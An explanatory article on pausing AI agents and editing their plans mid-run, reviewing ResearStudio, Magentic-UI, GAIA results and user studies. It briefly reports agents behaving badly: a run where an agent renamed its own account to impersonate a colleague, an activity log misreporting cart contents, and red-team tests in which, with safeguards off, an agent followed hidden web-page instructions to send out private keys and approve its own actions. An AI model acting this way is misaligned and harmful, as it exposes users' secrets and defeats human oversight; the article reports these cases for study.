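# Correcting an AI agent mid-task by pausing it and editing its plan

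## Pausing an agent, editing its plan and letting it go on

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it concludes that the task is finished. Agents search the web, write and test software and compile reports, sometimes for hours without anyone stepping in. A run is one attempt at a task. A mistake early in a run can spoil everything after it, so some systems let a person pause the run, read a log of what the agent has done, correct a plan or another file that both of them can edit, and let the agent continue. The person can then correct the one fact the agent got wrong without losing the rest of its work. It is less clear whether such a correction reliably turns a failing task into a successful one, because a lot has to go right between the person first suspecting a mistake and the agent finishing the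 task.

### The loop and the text the model sees

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. Anthropic documents the same loop for its coding agent, Claude Code. In its example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports success. A larger request can chain dozens of tool calls.

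People call the text that the model receives at each step its context window, though strictly the term means the maximum length of that text. The instructions, the model's earlier messages, its tool requests and their results all accumulate there.

This accumulation also lets an early error spread. Suppose an agent concludes at step 3 that a project uses one database when it actually uses another. That conclusion stays in the text, and the model reads it before making every later choice. Over time, the text also comes to include commands and files that the agent produced because of the mistake, all consistent with it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a longer path in which a retrieved statement introduces a false assumption, the assumption persists in the agent's memory, another agent reuses it, and an action based on it changes an outside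 system.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working at a command line. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw no error message until step 23, when it tried to add the pages to the project's version history. Every action in between was sensible given the assumption that the agent was in the right folder.

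### Why the plan sits in a file

A long run adds text to the model's context window. Engineers at Anthropic describe models as having a limited attention budget, so they may become less precise at finding information and reasoning over long stretches as the text grows. When the text nears its maximum length, the software compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

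A plan saved in a file persists outside the context window. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports that the agent Manus tends to create a file named todo.md for complex tasks and tick off items as it goes. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls, and each time Manus rewrites the list, the goals return to the end of the context, where the model is less likely to overlook them. Manus also uses files as memory, so the software can drop a web page's content from the context as long as it keeps the address. This is a builder's account of what worked, without measurements. A plan file is also short enough for a person to read, and they can edit it to change the agent's intended steps.

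Editing the plan file changes the copy on disk but not the copy in the agent's context, which stays as the agent last read it. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, describe a tool result as a snapshot of what a file contained when the agent read it, which does not change when the file does. In their example, an agent reads a shop's settings, which set the threshold for free shipping at an order total of 100. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, but when asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent still answers no.

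Even if the agent reads the corrected plan, the old version usually stays in its context, above the new one. Bolin explains that Codex keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the model's provider can reuse computation from the previous step. Even a change of settings in the middle of a run is added as a new message at the end. Ji also advises leaving earlier text unchanged, because at mid-2025 rates for Claude Sonnet, text that the provider had to process afresh cost ten times as much as text it could reuse. The old version remains even after a long break, since Anthropic's software restores the full earlier context when a user resumes a Claude Code session, including the files as the agent read them.

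Liu and colleagues list four ways for software to close the gap once it detects the change: replace the stale reading, attach a warning to it, leave it out of later prompts, or force the agent to read the file again. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a narrower guard, in which the software records when the agent last read a file and rejects any edit to a file that has changed since. This keeps the agent from overwriting the person's correction, but it doesn't help if the agent never writes to the plan and carries on from the version it remembers. The easiest remedy is for the person to tell the agent, when resuming it, that the plan has changed and that it should read the new version.

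### One correction from start to finish

In an invented example, a city library service asks an agent to find which of its twelve branches lost the most visitors between 2019 and 2024, write a page with a chart, and email it to the branch managers. The data is in a folder with one spreadsheet per branch. The agent starts with a plan file of five steps: read the spreadsheets, merge them into one table, compute the change for each branch, write the page, and send it. Beside step 2, it wrongly notes that the column "total" holds the visits. That column counts loans, and the visits are in a column headed "gate".

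1. Notice. The person is following the activity log, the running record of the agent's actions, tool calls and results, and sees a tiny branch with 90,000 visits a year. Something is off, though it isn't yet clear what.
2. Pause. The person halts the run. The software makes no further calls to the model, and the context and the files stay as they are.
3. Inspect. Reading back through the log, the person finds where the 90,000 came from, then the note in the plan, then the two columns in the spreadsheet. By now the agent has built the merged table and ticked off steps 2 and 3.
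4. Edit. The person corrects the note. The person must also untick steps 2 and 3 and delete the merged table, which is easy to forget. Otherwise the agent can read the corrected note, see that the merging is done, and draw its chart from the loans.
5. Resume. The agent reads the plan again, rebuilds the table from the right column and goes on to the page and the email. The 90,000 still stands higher up in its context, and it could yet copy the figure into the page.

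Yang and Weng (2025), in *ResearStudio*, built a research agent around this sequence, with the plan in a file named TODO.md.

Another way to keep a person involved is to have them approve actions before they happen. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code in its manual mode asks permission to edit a file or run most shell commands, but not to read files in the working folder. On several of its subscription plans, a classifier now makes most of these decisions instead of the person. In the library case, someone approving each action would have seen a request to merge twelve spreadsheets and approved it, because the action was harmless and the mistake was in an assumption behind it.

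Agents can also ask the user questions, and Claude Code has a tool for asking multiple-choice ones. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) counts such questions and the user's own interruptions as two forms of "co-tasking", in which person and agent carry out a task together. They differ in whether the agent or the user has the doubt. An agent that is unsure which column to use can ask, but the library agent was not unsure.

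Another option is to start over with a better instruction, such as "visits are in the column headed gate". Unlike a resumed run, a new run begins with a clean context that doesn't contain the stale figure. But the finished work is lost, and the agent may make a new mistake. Starting over without a better instruction is less promising, because blindly re-running an agent tends to reproduce the same errors, according to *PIVOT* (2026). A middle option is to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, from just before the mistake.

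Ji argues against clearing failed actions from the context, because a failed action that stays there with its error message gives the model evidence against trying the same thing again. That seems right for failures that produce an error message. The library agent's mistake produced none, so the person's correction is the only thing in its context that marks the old figures as wrong.

### Five conditions and their product

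For a run that would otherwise fail, the whole sequence succeeds only if five conditions hold.

1. The person notices in time. Zhao and colleagues separate the step at which the agent makes the decisive error, the step after which it never recovers, and the step at which the first visible sign appears. The stretch between the error and the point of no recovery is what they call the fix window. In the website case the steps were 2, 6 and 23, so anyone waiting for an error message would have been 17 steps late by this measure. But "never recovers" describes the agent on its own. A person could still have moved the pages to the right folder at step 23.
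2. The run stops before irreversible harm. A pause freezes the agent and leaves the rest of the world as the agent has already changed it. Wang and colleagues recount a run in which an agent was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have given the account its old name back. In the library case, the point of no return is the email.
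3. The correction is right. It has to reach the cause, and the person usually sees a symptom first. Typing over the 90,000 would mend one branch and leave eleven wrong. Wang and colleagues describe agents doing much the same to themselves: they replan, change the next action and keep the false belief, and the failure comes back in another form. (A language model annotated those runs, with no human check on its labels.)
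4. The agent takes the correction up. It must read the changed file and then give the new line more weight than the old one. How the correction arrives may matter here. In coding agents, as *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out, the software presents a project's instruction file to the model as an instruction, whereas code reaches it only as the output of a file-reading tool. An ordinary plan file would normally come in by the same route as the code. It may therefore carry less authority than a typed message from the user, though this is an inference and models will differ.
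5. The agent then finishes the task. The remaining steps have their own difficulties, and a correction to the second step is no protection against a new mistake in the fourth.

Write *N*, *S*, *C*, *U* and *F* for noticing, stopping, a right correction, uptake and finishing. The chance of rescue is then

$$P(\text{rescue}) = P(N)\,P(S \mid N)\,P(C \mid N,S)\,P(U \mid N,S,C)\,P(F \mid N,S,C,U)$$

where each factor is the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones did. Some invented figures show how this behaves. Let the person notice in time in 70% of failing runs, and let the other four chances be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The running product goes from 0.70 to 0.63, 0.57, 0.45 and finally 0.36. None of the five figures looks alarming, and yet the method rescues barely more than one failing run in three. A perfectly watchful person would raise the result to 0.52, and an agent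 that always took up corrections would raise it to 0.45. For a rescue rate of nine in ten, five equal factors would each have to be about 0.98.

The conditioning matters because the errors people notice in time are probably the glaring ones, which are also easier to correct. The third factor can therefore be higher among noticed errors than among errors in general, so multiplying averages from separate experiments on different tasks can mislead in either direction. An experiment on part of the sequence gives only an upper limit for the whole. If a researcher gives the agent a correct fix at a fixed step, well before any harm, the first three factors are 1 by construction, and the result measures only the last two.

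The recovery rate is the share of tasks that succeed with intervention, among those that fail without it. It leaves out tasks the agent would have completed correctly on its own. A person who pauses the agent during one of these tasks and edits its plan can make it fail, and the disruption rate is the share of these tasks that fail because of the intervention. Estimating either rate requires runs with and without the intervention, and a way to tell whether the final answer is right.

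*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used set of 466 questions for testing general assistants. Each question has a single short answer that a program can check, such as the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial. There are three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions need at most one tool and five steps, while the hardest may need any number of tools and steps.

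## ResearStudio and the plan kept in a TODO file

Yang and Weng presented ResearStudio in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. It is an open-source deep-research agent that answers a question by searching the web, reading files and running calculations, and then writes up the result. Yang and Weng call other agents of this kind "fire-and-forget" because the user can't correct them between submitting a question and receiving the answer. They found that none of the six other products they compared let users edit whichever file they chose during a run. The closest were the Canvas editors from OpenAI and Google, where users could edit text, and Skywork's agent, where they could edit slides and documents.

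### A planner, an executor and one list

ResearStudio divides the work between two language models. The Planner breaks the question into steps and writes them as a checklist in TODO.md, an ordinary text file. The Executor takes the first unfinished item and carries it out with tools. The Planner then reviews the result and updates the list, and the cycle repeats.

In one example, a user asks about the GDP of the United States. The Planner writes three items: gather historical data, plot it, and summarise it in a report. For the first item, the Executor runs two searches, opens a World Bank page, downloads the data with a terminal command and reads the resulting file. A typical run on a complex task takes about 25 steps and about 20 minutes.

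Yang and Weng call this arrangement "plan-as-document". The person and the two models work from the same list, so a change to the list should change what happens next. The browser window shows the list and the task's other files, all kept in a folder called the workspace. One panel streams the activity log, including the agent's reasoning. Others hold a file editor, a terminal where the user can run commands, and a field for messages to the agent.

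Users can correct more than the plan. ResearStudio displays each script before running it, and the user can edit it or switch it off. The user can also reject a search result, ask the agent to look further into one, or correct the text extracted from a document. But 25 steps in 20 minutes averages 48 seconds per step, which isn't long to read and judge a script, so anyone who wants to check something properly will need the pause button.

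Stopping ResearStudio before it does irreversible harm should be easier than stopping an agent that sends emails. ResearStudio gives each task its own isolated workspace and confines file changes and commands to that workspace. It also saves versions of files, so the user can go back to an earlier one. Yang and Weng call every action reversible. That seems right for files, but a rollback can't undo a request already sent to an outside website.

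### What pausing, editing and resuming do

When the user presses pause, the browser sends the server a request labelled with the task's identifier. The server then holds back all calls to language models, which stops both the Planner and the Executor.

Yang and Weng don't explain what happens to a command that is already running. The pause acts on calls to the models, so a script that has already started would presumably finish and write its output, which could overwrite a file the person is editing. A careful user would let the script finish, or stop it from the terminal, before changing anything.

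When the user saves an edited file, the browser sends the new content to the server, which writes it to the workspace and notifies the Executor. A diagram of this exchange also shows messages about the status of the files and the TODO list. It isn't clear whether the notice includes the new text or only signals that something changed. If it only signals a change, the Executor still has to open the file.

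It is similarly unclear whether the Planner, which wrote the list and has its own copy in context, reads the file before each update. The person's correction survives if it does, but if the Planner rewrites the list from its copy, the correction disappears the next time an item is finished, and the person may not notice. Agents can overlook edits to shared files, and the SWE-Touch experiments test for this.

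Resuming releases the calls the server was holding back. Yang and Weng don't describe any instruction to reread the plan at that point, but the user can send one as a message.

The division into Planner and Executor suggests putting a correction at the first unfinished item, because the Executor works on that item and is unlikely to miss the correction, provided the software reads the current file. A correction next to a ticked item is easier to miss, so the user also has to untick the item, as in the library example.

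### The Freon-12 case

Yang and Weng use a question from GAIA's hardest level to show the value of intervention. It concerns the volume of a container of Freon-12, a refrigerant, at the bottom of the Mariana Trench, the deepest part of the ocean.

The agent sensibly began by looking for the temperature and pressure, which it needed to find the density and then the volume. Its web search returned 1–4 °C for the water in the trench and 400 °C for hydrothermal vents, which are openings in the sea floor that release hot water. The agent chose 400 °C. It then picked a badly wrong density, and its final answer was off by orders of magnitude.

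A person watching the activity log would see that the 400 °C is nonsense, pause the run, write "use ambient temperature of 4°C" into TODO.md or a note file, and resume. This is the best-known example of correcting an agent through its plan, but the correction is hypothetical. Yang and Weng write that it would have guided the agent back to the correct path, but they don't report trying it, and the run they show is the failed one, in which nobody intervened.

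It also makes noticing sound easier than it may be, because vent water really is hot. During a 2016 expedition to the Marianas, an underwater vehicle's display showed about 290 °C at a depth of 3,285 metres, according to the US ocean agency NOAA (2016). A person who sees 400 °C in the log therefore can't dismiss it as a typing error. They need to know, or look up, that vents are local exceptions and that the water around them is close to freezing.

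A larger problem is that the temperature alone doesn't seem to explain the size of the error. A rough calculation with the ideal gas law shows why. The volume of one kilogram of a gas is

$$\frac{V}{m} = \frac{RT}{PM}$$

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *P* the pressure and *M* the mass of one mole. For Freon-12, *M* is 0.1209 kg, according to Air Liquide's *Dichlorodifluoromethane*, a gas supplier's data page. The weight of about 11 kilometres of seawater gives a pressure of roughly 1,100 bar at the bottom of the trench.

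| Assumption | 1 kg at 4 °C | 1 kg at 400 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal gas at 1,100 bar | 0.17 litres | 0.42 litres |
| Ideal gas at ordinary air pressure | 188 litres | 457 litres |
| Liquid | 0.72 litres | not a liquid |

The figure for the liquid comes from Hudson Technologies' *R 12 Pressure Temperature Chart*, which gives a density of 86.3 pounds per cubic foot at 40 °F, or about 4 °C. It is the most realistic of the figures for the trench. Air Liquide gives 111.8 °C as the critical temperature of Freon-12, above which no pressure can liquefy it. Freon-12 is therefore a liquid at 4 °C and 1,100 bar, and the pressure makes it slightly denser than the chart's figure.

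At trench pressure, heating an ideal gas from 4 °C to 400 °C multiplies its volume by only 2.4. Real Freon-12 departs from the ideal gas law there, but it would be dense even at 400 °C, so the true difference is probably smaller. An error of orders of magnitude appears only in the row for ordinary air pressure. I guess that the wrong pressure contributed to the error as much as the wrong temperature did, though the written account doesn't give the density that the agent used.

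If the agent did use a density for ordinary air pressure, the proposed correction to 4 °C might not have fixed the answer, because it doesn't determine which method the agent uses. The agent could have looked up the density of Freon-12 vapour at 4 °C and ordinary pressure, and its answer would still have been about 260 times too large. It could also have found the density of the liquid and come close. But GAIA accepts only an exact match with its reference answer, and at 4 °C the liquid density and the gas law give results that differ by a factor of four.

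The user would do better to state the pressure as well as the temperature, ask the agent to look up the density again, and untick any step that had used the 400 °C. Doing this takes more knowledge of the problem than spotting one odd number.

Someone could easily test the repair by saving a checkpoint just after the agent chose 400 °C, letting 20 copies continue untouched and 20 continue with the edited plan, and counting the right answers in each group. The untouched copies are needed because some might discover the mistake on their own.

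### What the GAIA scores measure

Yang and Weng report only scores from runs without human help. On GAIA's validation set, whose answers are public, ResearStudio answered 70.91% of questions correctly, ahead of the agents A-World (69.70%) and OWL (69.09%) and OpenAI's deep-research agent (67.36%). The set has 165 questions, according to Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page, so ResearStudio answered two more correctly than A-World (117 against 115).

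ResearStudio compared best with other agents on the hardest questions, scoring 61.54% at Level 3 against 47.60% for OpenAI's agent. At Level 1 it scored 77.36%, well behind A-World's 86.79%. Yang and Weng claim the highest score at Level 2, but their table shows a tie with A-World at 69.77%.

A lead of two questions means little on this set. *GAIA-Verified*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is a corrected version of the validation questions. Its audit found that 27 of the 165 were defective. Nine had a wrong reference answer, and 18 were beyond repair. The answers are also public, so an agent that searches the web could find them. One copy, Hugging Face's *Gaia links*, includes the human annotators' steps. Yang and Weng don't mention checking whether their agent came across such a page.

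The test set results are stronger evidence because Mialon and colleagues withheld the answers to 300 of their questions. ResearStudio scored 74.09% there, compared with 63.12% for A-World and 60.80% for OWL. At Level 3, it scored 59.18%, and both of the others scored below 33%.

Yang and Weng leave some details of the experiment unclear. They name OpenAI's o3 as the Executor for GAIA in one place and the smaller o4-mini in another. They give the maximum number of rounds between Planner and Executor as 30 in a table and 50 in the text. They also claim a better result than Manus in the abstract, but neither results table includes Manus. The uncertainty about the Executor matters most, because readers who don't know which model was used can't tell how much of the score to credit to the model and how much to the system around it.

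The scores also come from an earlier generation of models. GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all date from April 2025, according to Princeton's *HF Open Deep Research* page. The same page lists a run of a different open-source agent that used GPT-5, from August 2025. That run scored 62.80% and cost about $360. It scored lower than ResearStudio despite using a newer model, so the software around the model probably makes a large difference. Neither result shows what the best agents of 2026 can do on GAIA.

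Nobody collaborated with the agent in these runs, so the scores can't support Yang and Weng's conclusion that collaboration "enhances, rather than sacrifices, capability". They do support the weaker claim that an agent can have a pause button and an editable plan and still score well when nobody uses them. It is also unknown whether the plan file helps the agent itself, because there was no comparison with a version of ResearStudio that lacked it.

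### Expertise, attention and the missing user study

Yang and Weng acknowledge that their experiments don't quantify the benefit of human intervention. They also write that the method depends on the user's expertise to spot subtle errors, and that continuous monitoring can be mentally demanding. They consider ResearStudio better suited to experts than to novices.

Watching ten GAIA runs at 20 minutes each would take more than three hours. At ResearStudio's success rate, about three of the runs would fail, and with the invented rescue rate of 36% from earlier, the person watching would save about one of them. They could also make unnecessary corrections in the other seven or so, which would have succeeded anyway. Watching would be easier to justify on longer tasks where failure matters more, but those also take more time to watch.

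Yang and Weng propose future user studies to compare completion times with and without intervention and measure how often people correct errors. No such study of ResearStudio seems to have appeared since. The builders of Magentic-UI did test their system with simulated and real users.

They also propose alerts, in which an AI system flags possible errors so that the person doesn't have to watch everything. *An Interactive Paradigm for Deep Research*, by another group, describes a related system called SteER, which weighs the pros and cons at each decision point and either pauses for the user's input or continues alone. SteER scored up to 22.80% higher than other systems on alignment, or how well the report fits what the user wants, and readers preferred it on that measure in at least 85% of paired comparisons.

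This spares the user from watching for the right moment to intervene, but it addresses a different problem from factual errors. SteER's planning signals favor alignment, novelty and coverage, and a report can suit its reader while still containing a wrong temperature. It isn't clear that any of these signals would have made the system pause at 400 °C.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one case of researchers steering a long-running agent through written documents. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results in a research programme on neural-network design. The documents included a brief with the scientific question, the constraints and the computing budget. When progress stalled, the researchers amended the brief to favour structural changes over tuning settings. They also began requiring the agent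 to read its full research log at the start of each session, which addresses the problem of an agent working from outdated information.

These changes were strategic, and the researchers left all tactical decisions to the agent. Nobody had to find one wrong number in a log while the agent was relying on it, as the person in the Freon-12 case would have had to.

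## Magentic-UI and its tests with simulated and real users

Microsoft tested Magentic-UI, a system similar to ResearStudio, with 12 people and with a language model playing the user. *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* introduced the system in May 2025 as a research prototype for studying how people oversee agents. The system works largely through a web browser that the person can see and take over during a run.

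### The plan and the loop

One language model, the Orchestrator, directs several specialised agents. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer reads and converts files. The system also treats the user as an agent, called UserProxy, so the Orchestrator can hand them a step that the other agents can't complete, such as solving a CAPTCHA.

A plan is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. In one example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks for a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer use by agents. In the first of the plan's two steps, WebSurfer searches for the papers and collects their details. In the second, Coder puts the details into a file.

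Before anything runs, the person sees the plan in an editor. They can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or type a comment and ask for a new version. The Orchestrator generates an updated plan from these edits and shows it again, repeating this until the person accepts. The model therefore writes the last version, so it's worth checking that it still contains the edits.

After that, the Orchestrator keeps track of the number of the current step and repeats a short cycle:

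1. It fills in a "progress ledger", which records whether the plan needs replacing, whether the current step is complete, and which agent should do what next.
2. If the plan needs replacing, it writes a new one, taking into account the steps reached so far, and asks the person to approve it. The cycle then starts again.
3. Otherwise, if the current step is complete, it moves on to the next step. If there are no more steps, it writes the final answer.
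4. It sends the next instruction to the chosen agent.

The person can pause the run with a button or take control of the browser by clicking on it. They resume the run by sending a message.

In ResearStudio, a correction goes into a file that the agents work from, whereas in Magentic-UI, a correction typed during the run seems to enter the cycle at the ledger. The Orchestrator reads the message with the rest of the conversation and decides whether to replace the plan, change the next instruction or carry on as before. Mozannar and colleagues write that users can adjust upcoming steps during a pause, but the published loop has no step for detecting such a change. Uptake, the fourth of the five conditions, therefore depends on how the Orchestrator fills in the ledger.

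Another difficulty is that the step number only goes up. Suppose the library agent has merged its spreadsheets and is drawing the chart when the person points out the right column. The cycle can't take the agent back to the merging step, so the Orchestrator has to detect that the finished table is wrong and write a new plan that repeats the merge.

A change made in the browser is more direct. If the person selects a different seat on a shuttle bus, the selection changes even if the Orchestrator has not registered it. The interface still reminds the person to tell the agent what they changed.

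The plan is also coarse. On GAIA, the median plan had two steps, and an agent can take many actions or change its approach within a step without going back to the Orchestrator. An assumption like the 400 °C in the Freon-12 case would most likely arise within a step, so the plan wouldn't show it and a person would have to find it among the individual actions in the log.

### Action guards

Before an agent acts, Magentic-UI passes the proposed action through an "action guard". The developers label each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling never is, and clicking a button may be. The system carries out actions labelled "never" immediately and asks the person to approve or reject those labelled "always". For those labelled "maybe", a separate language model decides whether to ask, based on the action and the history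 of the run, and it is instructed to ask when unsure.

In the library example, the guard would stop the run before the email went out, but the person would catch the wrong figures only if they opened and checked the page.

The pause for approval would also be a convenient time to correct the agent, but the guard accepts only yes or no. Four of the 12 people in the user study wanted a third option. Six thought the system shouldn't have to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, which suggests that people may stop taking such requests seriously after seeing many of them.

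The builders also tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded with the default settings. With the safeguards off, the agent followed hidden instructions to send out private keys and to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions.

### A language model in the user's place

For the simulated-user experiment, Mozannar and colleagues took 162 questions from GAIA's validation set. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, ran all the agents. In one condition, a stronger model, o4-mini, played the user. In the other, GPT-4o played the user with side information about each question, including a human annotator's written steps for solving it. Neither simulated user had tools.

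The simulated user commented on the plan before the run, responded when the agent asked for help, and supplied an answer if the agent finished without one.

| | Agent alone | Stronger model as user | User with side information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 30.3% (49) | 42.6% (69) | 51.9% (84) |
| Tasks where the agent asked for help | none | 4.3% (7) | 10% (about 16) |
| Requests per task, where it asked | none | 1.7 | 1.1 |
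| Tasks where the user supplied the answer | none | not reported | 18% (about 29) |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages. There were 20 more correct answers with the stronger model and 35 more with the side information. Chance alone is unlikely to explain either gain. Treating the conditions as separate samples gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 23 percentage points for the gain with the stronger model and 11 to 32 for the gain with the side information.

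It is much harder to tell what produced the gains. In the condition with side information, the simulated user supplied the final answer in about 29 tasks. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of these answers were right, but many probably were, because the annotator's steps often include the answer and the simulated user could have copied it. If all of them were right, and the agent alone would have failed all of those tasks, they would account for about 29 of the 35 extra correct answers.

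Mozannar and colleagues tuned the simulated user's prompt so that it would guide the agent without revealing the answer, but it still revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks in which the agent gave a final answer, or about eight tasks. Together with the fallback, this affects about 37 tasks, slightly more than the whole gain. That is an upper limit on how many successes depended on the simulated user's answers, since some of the answers it supplied may have been wrong and the agent might have solved some of the tasks without them. Scoring the 29 fallback tasks as failures would show how much of the gain came from the agent's own answers, and the existing records should be enough to do it.

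The condition with the stronger model is easier to interpret because its simulated user had no annotator's steps to copy. But the agent asked that user for help in only seven tasks, so its requests can explain at most seven of the 20 extra correct answers. The other 13 or more came from comments on the plan, answers the user supplied at the end, or luck. If the comments produced most of the gain, this would be evidence for reviewing a plan before the run, which is easier than catching a mistake during it.

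The agent rarely asked for help given how often it failed. Working alone, it got 113 of the 162 questions wrong. Even if all its requests in the side-information condition were about those questions, it asked about only 14% of them. This is partly because the builders instructed the Orchestrator to do its best with the other agents before turning to the user.

Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users gave input only when the system asked for it. These users didn't watch the log, notice mistakes or pause a run, so the experiment didn't test the first two of the five conditions. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the figures are a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time with any kind of input.

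This argument isn't fair, because the simulated users differed from people in other ways too. One had a worked solution to every question, both responded every time the system called on them, and neither could spoil a good run by interrupting it. A real person might do better by stepping in at the right moment, or worse by missing the mistake or correcting something that was already right, so the figures could be too low or too high.

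They also don't separate rescued tasks from spoiled ones. A net gain of 35 could mean 35 tasks rescued and none spoiled, or 45 rescued and 10 spoiled. If none were spoiled, the recovery rate in the side-information condition would be 35 out of 113, or 31%, but that rate reflects all the help given, including the answers supplied at the end.

The agent in this experiment was weak even for its time. Magentic-UI running alone on o4-mini scored 42.52% on GAIA's test set, when the leading entry had scored 80.04%. A stronger agent leaves fewer failures for a user to repair, and I expect the remaining ones to be harder to spot.

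### Twelve people and three tasks

In the study with real users, 12 participants each spent an hour with Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at the same time: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The researchers chose tasks that would need checking.

Seven participants edited the plan before the run, usually to add a preference. Mozannar and colleagues report that ten changed parts of it while the agent was working, "with varying degrees of success". Four participants thought that the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it didn't incorporate their changes. One of them had added an option to the plan and found that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". These complaints are consistent with the Orchestrator reading a correction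 and carrying on as before, but nobody traced their cause.

Mozannar and colleagues don't give success rates for the tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report them in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The two papers appear to describe the same study, since the tasks are nearly identical and many of the quotations match. These rates exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

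| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pizza | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna appetizers | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In total, 16 of 31 attempts went wrong even with a person overseeing them, and the marking was generous. Only one appetizer list was fully correct, but the researchers also accepted three that they considered reasonable and another because the participant had noticed the error and found it acceptable.

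In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The activity log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Users can't fully rely on the log because it includes the agent's own description of its actions, which can be wrong just as its answer can.

The aquarium task shows how a correction can fail even after the person notices the mistake. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for the resident price, but Magentic-UI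 failed to provide it.

Other participants noticed a problem but didn't correct it. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and considered this "probably good enough". Another saw that it was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The list of five conditions doesn't include whether a person thinks a mistake is worth correcting once they have noticed it. That probably depends on how much the task matters to them, and nobody in the study was going to pay for the aquarium passes.

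Most participants complained that the system was slow, and several wanted to leave it running while they did something else. One said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Someone who isn't watching will usually find a mistake only after the agent has built on it. Four participants therefore asked for a way to change an earlier step and rerun the task from there. Magentic-UI periodically saves its agents' state so that a session can resume later, but it didn't let participants go back to an earlier step and rerun from it.

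For people who do run several tasks at once, running time may help them decide which one to check. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful runs 237 seconds. A run that takes much longer than usual is more likely to be failing, although a confident mistake like the library agent's may not make the run any longer.

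The study had no comparison group in which the agent worked alone, so it can't show how many tasks succeeded or failed because of the participants. All 12 participants worked for a large technology company and knew something about agents, but none had used Magentic-UI before. They might have done better with more practice, and several said they were still learning what the system could do.

### Later versions and follow-up studies

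Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested whether a better display would help people find mistakes. In their last study, 12 new participants each judged eight finished answers from Magentic-UI running on GPT-5, half of which were wrong. Participants saw the ordinary log for every answer. For half of the answers, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, both linked to the relevant places in the log.

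The new display raised the number of correct judgements from 35 to 37 out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came from no longer rejecting correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 before. They also knew that their job was to look for mistakes, which gives them an advantage over someone who has left the agent running in the background.

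Microsoft has since replaced Magentic-UI with a system for much smaller models. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, from May 2026, describes a successor that plans step by step to make it easier to change course. The user can still pause the run, take control of the browser and approve critical actions. Microsoft also adjusted when the browser model stops for approval, so that these stops no longer block useful work such as filling in forms. The announcement doesn't mention a full plan that the user can edit before the run. The earlier version remains available on a separate branch of the code, according to Microsoft's *MagenticLite*.

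Planning one step at a time could make it easier for the agent to follow corrections, because it has no earlier plan to stick to. But it also means a person has no full plan in which to catch a wrong assumption early. MagenticLite condenses earlier interactions into short summaries, which could drop a correction typed early in the run. Microsoft Research reports results on a web-browsing benchmark but none on people correcting the agent.

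*Plover* (2026), a separate project for agents that click and type in graphical interfaces, is built around the plan. Its screen shows whether the plan is a draft, a proposal or locked, and whether the agent is planning, executing, paused or waiting for the user. It also saves each version of the plan, which helps with a problem raised by three participants in the Magentic-UI study, who wanted to see more clearly what changed when the agent replanned. When the plan changes during a run, Plover keeps the progress made so far, which saves time as long as none of it depends on the mistake being corrected.

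## What people do when they can edit an agent's plan

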